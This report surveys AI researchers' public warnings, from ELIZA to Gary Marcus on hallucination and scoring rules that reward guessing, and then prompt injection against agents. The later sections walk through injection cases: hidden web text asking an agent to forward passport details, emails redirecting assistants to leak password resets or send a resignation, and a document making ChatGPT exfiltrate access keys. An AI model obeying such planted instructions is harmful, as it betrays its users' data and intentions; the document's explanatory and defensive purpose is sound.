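# Public warnings by AI researchers about the reliability and safety of deployed systems

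## What counts as a public warning about AI, and who gives one

AI researchers have warned the public about their field's products since the 1970s, and far more often since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. They testify to legislatures, sign open letters, give keynotes and write newsletters. Some warn that the products produce made-up information. Others worry about criminals hijacking the products, companies selling them on unchecked claims, or machines that people can no longer correct. Many other AI researchers think these worries are exaggerated.

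A public warning here means a claim, addressed to people outside the field, that an AI system in use or about to enter use fails or endangers people. A system is in use, or deployed, once people outside its developer's own tests use it or are subject to it, as job applicants are when a program sorts their CVs. A technical paper for specialists counts only once somebody takes its argument to the public. Speculation about machines that nobody is building does not count, though this line is blurry. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction, a risk that its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes to "advanced, future AI systems". This report still includes the statement because the heads of companies already selling the forerunners of such systems signed it.

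### How a chatbot produces text, and what an agent adds

Most recent warnings concern language models. Developers train such a program on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer and act. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by the first stage alone, as a program that learns to estimate how likely a token (a character, word or string) is, given the text around it. To answer a question, the program starts with the question's text, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the models similarly in written testimony to US senators in May 2023. He called them "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to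 the auto-complete function on a phone (reproduced in beSpacific, *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*).

Nothing in this loop checks the output against the world, so the model produces false sentences by the same steps as true ones, and they read just as fluently. Researchers call a false statement that a language model presents as fact a "hallucination". Further training or a connection to a search engine can make hallucinations rarer, so someone has to measure how often a given product is wrong rather than infer it from the observation that a model "only predicts text".

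A chatbot's text goes to a person, who decides what to do. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, files or email, which takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model still only produces text, but the software around it scans that text for commands ("search flights, Lisbon to Oslo, 14 May"), runs them, and adds the results to the text from which the model predicts its next words. In this example, the cycle repeats until the model produces a command to pay for a flight. Anything the software fetches, including a stranger's web page, goes into the same text as the user's instructions.

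### Capability, reliability, security and safety

If people argue about whether a company's travel-booking agent works, they may well be arguing about four different properties.

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. For example, an agent might be able to put together a three-leg journey within budget in two minutes. An audience sees this capability in a demonstration.

Reliability is how consistently the system does the task correctly, including on unusual inputs and repeated attempts. Say a booking takes ten steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole booking then comes out right with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. A customer who books twelve trips a year gets through the year without a single mistake with probability $0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$. The presenter on stage and the annoyed customer can both be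 describing the same product accurately. (Real errors are unlikely to be independent. They probably bunch on odd cases, such as a surname with an apostrophe, so some customers would see none and others would see many.)

Security is how well the system holds up when somebody tries to make it misbehave. A hotel's web page might contain a line in white text on a white background telling the agent to forward the traveller's passport details. If the agent obeys that line as if its user had written it, the hotel has carried out a prompt injection. The 99% figure offers little reassurance here, because an attacker deliberately looks for a case that works and then tries it on everybody.

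Safety is about whether people come to harm, and it depends heavily on where a system is used. A flight booked for the wrong day costs money, but the same error rate in a program that answers questions about drug interactions could kill someone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the most persistent critic in this history, argued in the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) that AI had been useful mostly where reliability did not need to be high. If a system recommends one of his books to someone who doesn't like it, he said, that person wastes $25, while errors in driving and medicine can be far more serious. A system can also be unsafe without malfunctioning. An agent that does exactly what its user asks will do the same for a fraudster, so developers add safeguards, which are training, filters, monitoring and access limits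 meant to stop harmful output or actions. They also work on alignment, which means making a system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

### Who speaks, and from where

Most types of people who give public warnings about AI appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, testified beside two company executives, Altman and IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery. The committee also received a letter from Ed Stackhouse, a member of the union for workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other warnings come from commentators, who write about AI for a general readership, and from former employees such as Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and once oversaw ethical AI research at Google. People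 move between these roles or hold several at once. Marcus, for example, has also founded AI companies, sold one to Uber and written a newsletter.

People who give warnings differ in what they know about a system and what they risk by speaking. An employee may know the results of internal tests but risks a job by discussing them. An academic can talk freely but often has to test the product from outside. Marcus complained to the senators that he did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, though he guessed that Altman did. Executives have inside access but also have something to sell. When several of them signed the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy.

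The channel of a warning also matters, because witnesses at a hearing speak under oath and can face follow-up questions. At one hearing, Altman answered a question about his biggest nightmare by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. The chair asked again, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

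An open letter allows no such exchange. It gets its force from its signatories, who must all accept the wording, which may explain why the most famous example is one sentence long. A keynote speaker has more room for argument and qualification. In *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, slides from the week after the hearing, Marcus granted that language models have "real and immediate applications" and advised users to consider the consequences of an error and whether they can catch it. An employee who warns by resigning and stating the reason gives up the job and can use that channel only once.

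Newsletters let writers return to their old claims. In 2022, Marcus argued in Nautilus' *Deep learning is hitting a wall* that the dominant technique in AI was at its best when "rough-ready results" would do. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he reviewed that essay himself and marked several of its claims "Still true".

### From ELIZA to the open letters

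Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who invented the first chatbot, gave the first of these warnings. He wrote the chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. In his original paper, he described the central issue as "one of text manipulation". The program looked for a keyword in the user's text and applied a rule attached to that keyword. For example, it changed "I am" followed by any words to "How long have you been" followed by the same words. If no rule fitted, it printed a stock phrase such as "please go on".

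Weizenbaum's secretary, trying ELIZA for the first time, asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. The tendency to credit a program with understanding is now called the "ELIZA effect". It need not involve deception, since users "went along with the illusion", according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* Some of Weizenbaum's colleagues saw an opportunity for computer therapy. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted it, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths offering it for a few dollars a session.

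Weizenbaum replied with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them, including work that demands wisdom. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and wrote that using computer psychotherapists would be moral if they cured people. Unlike McCarthy, Weizenbaum did not think any success rate could settle the matter.

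*The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on Weizenbaum's book, directly links ELIZA to OpenAI's choice of a chat format for ChatGPT. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who counts Weizenbaum as an influence, told Smithsonian magazine that likening modern chatbots to ELIZA was like likening a 747 to the Wright brothers' plane. Both can be right, because ELIZA is good evidence that people attribute understanding on very thin grounds, but poor evidence about what a far larger program can or can't do.

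Marcus warned about a weakness in the technology itself. In November 2012, when researchers were celebrating deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), he wrote in *The New Yorker* that it was "a better ladder", and that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. He had found the underlying problem in the 1990s, while comparing neural networks with children learning English verbs. He told the Carnegie Council that the networks did well on new examples close to ones they had already seen and badly on examples far from them. An anonymous reviewer accused him of a "terrorist attack" on the field. By 2021 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, was calling the same weakness a serious problem. In 2012 the criticism mattered mainly to researchers. It became a warning about products once companies put neural networks into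 cars and clinics, where most situations are familiar but failures in unfamiliar ones cause harm.

In 2021, Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to there being a person behind a text. The harms listed in the paper include biased and abusive output and recruitment material that extremists could produce easily. The paper also cites a case involving an earlier technology, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The claim that language models understand nothing is still disputed, and the paper was about models from the time of GPT-3 and before. Its account of readers does not depend on that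 claim, since fluent text hides mistakes from anyone who cannot check the original.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited *Stochastic Parrots* in the footnotes of its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and warned of "loss of control of our civilization". Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,000; the institute's page now shows 31,810. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors were unhappy about the citation. In a reply that the DAIR Institute (2023) published on 31 March, they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a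 privilege that some of us don't have". According to the news site ForkLog, Gebru objected that the letter credited the models with "human-competitive intelligence", a claim her paper had counted among the biggest harms.

The people who warn about AI were already divided when the Senate hearing opened that May. Senator Richard Blumenthal began it by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Marcus spoke of the "inherent unreliability" of current systems and described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He also raised Auto-GPT, an early agent that had direct internet access and could write code, and predicted "drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences". Altman agreed that the technology could "go quite wrong" and asked for licensing of the most powerful models. He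 also told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's deployed tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and that users were fairly sophisticated about checking for mistakes. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before.

The extinction statement followed two weeks later and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, among them Altman, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another deep-learning pioneer. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted the conspicuous absence of Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta. In May 2024, 25 scientists made the case at greater length in the journal *Science*. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications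 concerned safety, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, and they asked governments to require companies to show that their systems cannot cause harm, as aircraft makers already must.

### The four warnings and the reply

This history has produced four warnings. Marcus and others hold that language models are unreliable because they fail in ways that are hard to predict, especially on cases unlike their training data. A more recent warning is that nobody can secure an agent that reads strangers' text and can act on it. Some critics criticize sellers for marketing products on claims that no independent party has tested. The warning with the highest stakes is that AI systems may escape human control, leaving people unable to correct or stop them. Those who think the warnings are exaggerated answer that the systems keep getting more accurate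 and that the worst scenarios depend on machines nobody has built.

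## The warning that language models cannot be relied on

Marcus has made much the same technical argument against neural networks since the 1990s. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who has researched AI for more than 30 years, now makes a similar one. They argue that a language model approximates patterns in text and has no reliable picture of the world to check its sentences against. As a result, they say, it makes unpredictable mistakes and states them as confidently as its correct answers. The later steps of this argument depend on the earlier ones, and some steps have better evidence than others.

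### From patterns to errors

In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for Communications of the ACM, Marcus told Hoffmann that neural networks are "function approximators". A function is a rule that turns an input into an output, and Marcus insists that approximating a rule is different from learning it. In 1998 he described an experiment with a very simple rule, $f(x) = x$, which returns the number it is given. He trained small networks only on even numbers, written in binary. The networks gave the right output for some even numbers they hadn't seen before, but they failed systematically on odd ones.

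The training data explain why. They contained only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary (six is 110, while seven is 111), so a network that always puts a 0 in the last place gets every training example right. A person would probably have guessed that the job was to copy the number. Both rules fit the training examples and give different answers only for odd numbers. Researchers now call this problem distribution shift, in which the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained on.

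Marcus's networks were tiny, but he rejects the argument that a model trained on a large part of the internet avoids the problem because it has seen odd numbers and almost everything else. He told Hoffmann that six researchers at Apple had found the same weakness in modern models. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society in London, reported by the trade publication R&D World, he complained that people had been promising him for a quarter of a century to fix the problem with "a little bit more data".

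Marcus said that language models fail at the river-crossing puzzle, in which a traveller has to ferry several passengers over in a small boat without leaving the wrong ones together, because they have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat. Their solutions looked like the right answer but contained absurd twists. In Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings*, he also gives the example of Galactica, a Meta model that in 2022 produced the claim that Elon Musk had died in a car collision in March 2018. A program that kept a list of people and whether they were alive could have looked him up, but Galactica could only predict which words were likely to follow others.

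Errors like these show that any picture of the world a model has is unreliable, but not that it has none. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus tried to close this gap by arguing that good output is weak evidence about what produced it. They granted that language models had solved some open problems in mathematics, but recalled a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, without any sign of reasoning beyond that task. The experiment is a fair warning against reading too much into a test score, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a product, who mainly wants to know how often it fails and on what.

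Marcus and Wooldridge would say that nobody can tell users which tasks they can rely on language models for. In the keynote, Marcus listed models that can't label the parts of an elephant, draw five hands when someone asks for three, and generate wiring diagrams that could kill anyone who followed them. In *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), the Royal Society's announcement of a lecture he gave that February, Wooldridge called the systems "hopelessly inconsistent" and "comically suggestible". He wrote that the public had expected AI to be relentlessly logical and got something easy to steer into fantasy. Some people who sell the systems agree that they are uneven. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the technology as "very jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks and still poor at some basic ones.

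Unevenness would matter less if users could predict it. People can work around a calculator that fails on numbers above ten digits, but they can't easily work around a system that does brilliant work one day and makes up a court case the next, especially if its tone doesn't change. Wooldridge wrote that the systems have no sense of the limits of their knowledge. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues that compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input.

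Wooldridge fears that one spectacular accident could end public trust in AI, as the Hindenburg fire of 1937 did for airships. The accidents he imagines include a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-powered hack that grounds airlines around the world, and the collapse of a major company after an AI system does something stupid. The analogy is loose, since aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway, but his scenarios don't depend on it. They could happen wherever a company uses a poorly understood system for work in which a rare error could do great damage.

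### Why models guess

Wooldridge wrote that these systems "can't tell" what is true. The right response depends heavily on whether they are unable to tell or merely fail to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) approached the question mathematically. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but readers can check the proof themselves.

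They began by asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. Kalai was born in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave three wrong dates, "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

To explain such errors, Kalai and colleagues linked writing to sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half random errors, and the task of sorting the true from the false. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns every statement a probability. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The authors proved that

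$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes something false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$, which is usually small, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The inequality follows from the two ways a model can misclassify a statement. If it labels an error valid, it has given that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it labels a true statement invalid, it has given that statement too little probability, and the missing probability goes mostly to errors when errors far outnumber truths. The factor of 2 corrects for the pile being half true statements and half errors. A model that can't sort true from false will therefore write falsehoods, even if its training data contain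 none.

Birthdays are a good example because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, in which it only learns to predict text. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in the data many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher can estimate how often she will see a new species from the share of her sightings that were of species she has seen only once.

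The term $\delta$ bears on Wooldridge's claim that the systems have no sense of their limits. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. The first stage of training pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration, because it tends to scale the model's higher probabilities up or down if that would improve its predictions. Tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions found it well calibrated at this stage. So at least some models contain usable information about how likely they are to be right, though their wording may not show it. Marcus and Wooldridge are right about the tone of the answers, but Wooldridge's claim about limits is too strong.

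Developers could use the second stage of training to bring that information out, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On these tests, a guess always has a better chance of scoring than "I don't know", since even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

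Two hypothetical models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing the answer to each of the other 30. The first answers "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, and on average it gets 6 more right, makes 24 false statements and scores 76, so a developer who wants to top the rankings will train the second model.

The authors propose telling the model, in the instructions to each question, to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with confidence $p$ that answers scores, on average,

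$$p - (1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess at 60% confidence then scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average, so the model does better to abstain.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
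| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

With the penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example keeps its 70 points and the guessing one drops to 4.

### Is abstaining enough?

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have been through just the first stage of training. As a counterexample, they describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. In its summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI says that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

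Some readers drew the opposite conclusion. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the paper while telling students that hallucinations are inevitable. The title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), may have encouraged that reading. The two papers are compatible, because a calibrated model that answers every question must make some things up, but a model can avoid this by declining to answer.

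It is easy to make a language model abstain, but hard to make it abstain on the right questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, on 100 questions without giving it the evidence it was meant to rely on. The model answered all 100. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was missing, it abstained on all 100. Abstaining was the right response to every question, so a program that always abstained would also have got a perfect score.

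The database with a calculator gives Marcus's side a good argument, because it is old-fashioned, rule-based software, which is roughly what Marcus has been recommending. It shows that some program can avoid hallucinating, but it is weak evidence about a program that will discuss anything with anybody. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and others, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output.

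A confidence threshold is also only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates. If a question looks like a familiar one but differs in a detail that matters, a model might be 95% confident and wrong, and penalties for wrong answers on familiar questions would not have taught it to be less confident. Marcus's even-number problem therefore applies to a model's confidence as well as its answers. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among the causes of error and don't claim to have solved it. They also warn that connecting a model to a search engine doesn't fully solve the problem, since ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds no answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on 24% of the questions it answers with 76% confidence.

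Test makers also have to adopt the new scoring. Of ten popular tests examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Finally, abstaining can do more harm when a machine is in the middle of a task than when a chatbot declines to answer. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) recounts how some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on when they encountered dead traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping was probably better than guessing, but it blocked the road.

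Still, the mathematics does not show that a language model must state falsehoods with confidence, so it does not justify the word "cannot". Some of the errors that critics cite have also turned out to be ordinary engineering problems. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The remaining claim is that products still guess too often and that their users can't tell when, which has to be settled by measuring those products.

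### Marcus's remedy

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with classical AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules that a programmer can read. Researchers call this combination neurosymbolic AI. Marcus compares it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. He thinks language models provide only the fast one.

The river-crossing puzzle shows how such a hybrid could work. A neural network reads the puzzle and translates it into a table of who is on which bank, how many the boat holds, and who must not be left with whom. This table is a small world model, a structured record of the things in a situation and how they relate. The network then proposes a move, and a conventional program checks it against the rules. If the move is legal, the program updates the table. If it is illegal, such as putting three passengers in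 a boat for two, the program rejects it before it reaches the user.

Marcus's favourite success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of biological molecules, which does one specialised job extremely well. He counts it as neurosymbolic, though one could also describe it as a neural network with a lot of expert design around it. Vincent Carchidi, an analyst at the New Lines Institute in Washington, proposes a similar remedy, but his argument does not depend on whether machines reason. He defines reliability as accuracy plus consistency, notes that language models guarantee neither, and wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on neurosymbolic research for uses in which failures injure people.

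The main objection comes from the history of the field. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in an essay called "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that use more computing power keep outperforming methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. Hand-written rules are a clear case of such knowledge. They work for a puzzle with a boat because someone can list everything that matters. Nobody has a list of rules for deciding whether a summary is fair or a symptom is worrying, and people ask chatbots those kinds of questions. If the network has to fill in the table itself, it can make mistakes, which the checker will then enforce.

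R&D World reports that Sutton has since praised Marcus for his work on "the limitations of LLMs" (large language models), and Marcus likes to quote him. But one can agree that language models are limited without thinking that symbolic methods would fix them. Brockman adds the commercial objection that maintaining separate systems is hard when computing power is scarce, which is why OpenAI is betting on a single architecture for text, speech and images.

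Marcus concedes part of this. He told Hoffmann that a hybrid "might get us part of the way there" but "won't be sufficient" for a system that can watch something and work out its structure for itself. The missing piece is the world model, on which his whole diagnosis depends. His remedy is therefore plausible for narrow tasks with clear rules, but a remedy for other tasks still has to be researched.

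### Marcus in autumn 2026

In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* summed up Marcus's core belief: generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. On 9 September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus asked the public to stop using it and wrote that the leading laboratories were, by their own admission, doing something dangerous without a serious plan for the risks. He was reacting partly to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had just publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

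Marcus doesn't share the fear that machines will wipe out humanity. He thinks people are too widely spread, diverse and resilient for that, and that they would fight back. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote, using the field's slang for the probability of disaster. He worries about catastrophes short of extinction, such as AI-designed pathogens, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He insisted that the machines are "too unreliable", not "too smart", and that people are giving them too much power anyway.

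He therefore asked for a pause on building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust to follow instructions, and for an end to its internet access. The pause would last until developers could ensure reliability, and in the meantime he would go back to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. He pointed out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website on its own. He answered the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it was time to make a deal with China. He presented the boycott as a last resort, because he had lost faith in the US government since his Senate testimony.

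The argument is weak in places because determinism makes a program repeatable, not necessarily correct. A deterministic Galactica could have falsely announced Musk's death every time. Unreliability also isn't the main problem in all of the catastrophes he describes. Someone who wants help with a pathogen would find a model more useful if it followed instructions reliably. The argument is stronger for cases where a powerful system carries out a hack that its operators neither wanted nor foresaw.

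On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Trump signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps that largely lets them police themselves, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). On 5 October, Marcus told Fox Business that AI will cost human lives and that the White House's approach is insufficient, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). Later that month, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus acknowledged that friends of his had got a lot out of the technology, mainly for coding, but thought it easy to argue that it had been a net loss for society.

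## The warning that AI agents cannot be secured

Marcus wants to keep AI off the internet until developers can trust it to follow instructions. Security researchers have a different worry, prompt injection, in which an agent may obey a stranger's hidden text as readily as its user. Better obedience alone would not prevent this. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, coined the term in 2022. He and others argue that nobody knows how to stop such attacks reliably, and some of them doubt that anyone will find a way with the present kind of language model.

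### Why the fix for databases doesn't carry over

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took up the problem in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, one of its technical directors, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. A website might take whatever a visitor types into a search box and paste it into a command for its database. If the visitor types a piece of a command, a badly built site will run it. Programmers solved this by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as something to look up, even if it contains a command.

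A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the material it reads as one text. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV asking for approval. Developers can make this attack less likely to work by putting labels around the CV and training the model to give less weight to commands inside them. But the labels are just more text, and the training only shifts probabilities, so nothing in the model rules the attack out. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases can also miss the hidden line, because people can reword a sentence in endless ways.

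David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He expects the risk to remain however well developers defend against it, and recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. He also fears a repeat of the attacks on databases, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but most had not yet protected themselves.

### Willison's three conditions

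In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) described the conditions under which an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data. The agent must have access to private data, be exposed to untrusted content, and be able to send data out. He argued that an agent that meets all three conditions is dangerous even if each of its tools looks harmless.

An email assistant has all three by default. The inbox holds contracts, medical letters and password-reset emails. Anyone who knows the address can send text that the assistant will read, and the assistant can send email. If its owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages and one of them contains an instruction to forward the password resets to a stranger, the assistant may do so, and the owner might not notice.

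The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, unlike in "jailbreaking", where the user talks a model into breaking its developer's rules. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

He listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Slack and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That works when one company controls the whole product, but less well when users connect tools from different makers, because any tool that contacts an outside server can send data out.

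Willison's conditions are about data theft, but prompt injection can do harm without it. The applicant with the doctored CV sends no data anywhere and only needs the recruiter to believe the score.

### Schneier and Whittaker

Bruce Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, has changed his mind about whether prompt injection can be solved. In a 2024 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*, he expected that some researcher would eventually separate data from commands. By August 2025, a researcher had planted hidden instructions in a shared document that made ChatGPT search the victim's files for access keys and send them out. Schneier (2025) responded in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

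In January 2026, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan tried to explain in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* why people are harder to trick than AI agents. A drive-through worker asked for a burger, fries and the contents of the cash drawer does not hand over the money. They attribute this to the worker's sense of who is asking, what the job involves and when something feels off. They think an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of the three. For a restaurant, they recommend a fast and secure agent that only takes food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

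The essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but later says that nobody knows whether a model immune to it is possible. The second statement is easier to defend. David C's argument shows why the fix for databases doesn't work against prompt injection, but it does not prove that no other design could work.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, makes an argument that would hold even if agents could be perfectly defended against attacks. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, but an agent that handles messages for its user has to read them on the device after decryption. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following the family group chat. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*,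 Whittaker said this would require access to her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal, as well as the ability to message her siblings in her name. She said that, for Signal, this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor".

She warns that attackers could hijack such an agent, most likely through prompt injection. She is also concerned about the company that runs it. In TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, she pointed out that an agent this powerful would almost certainly send the messages to a cloud server for processing. Signal's encryption would still work, but it would no longer keep the conversation private.

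Users have always been free to show their messages to somebody else, which is a good defence of deliberately giving an agent one conversation. It is a weaker defence of an agent built in by the maker of the phone's operating system, because Signal then cannot promise privacy to anyone on that phone. The siblings in the group chat may not have agreed to either arrangement.

### What developers concede and measure

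OpenAI largely accepts the diagnosis. In October 2025 it launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type. Fortune (2025) reported that it came with one mode in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts, and another that requires users to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that the company had trained to attack the browser. The model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and tries again. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive the user's resignation instead.

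OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks, but the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The comparison is only partly fair. People use email despite fraud, but a trick that fools one person may not fool the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses until the developer changes it.

Training against more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test by researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities. They retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. Under the worst of three new attacks, the first copy failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the second on 11. The researchers suspect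 the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. The test was small, but three of its four set-ups gave the same pattern.

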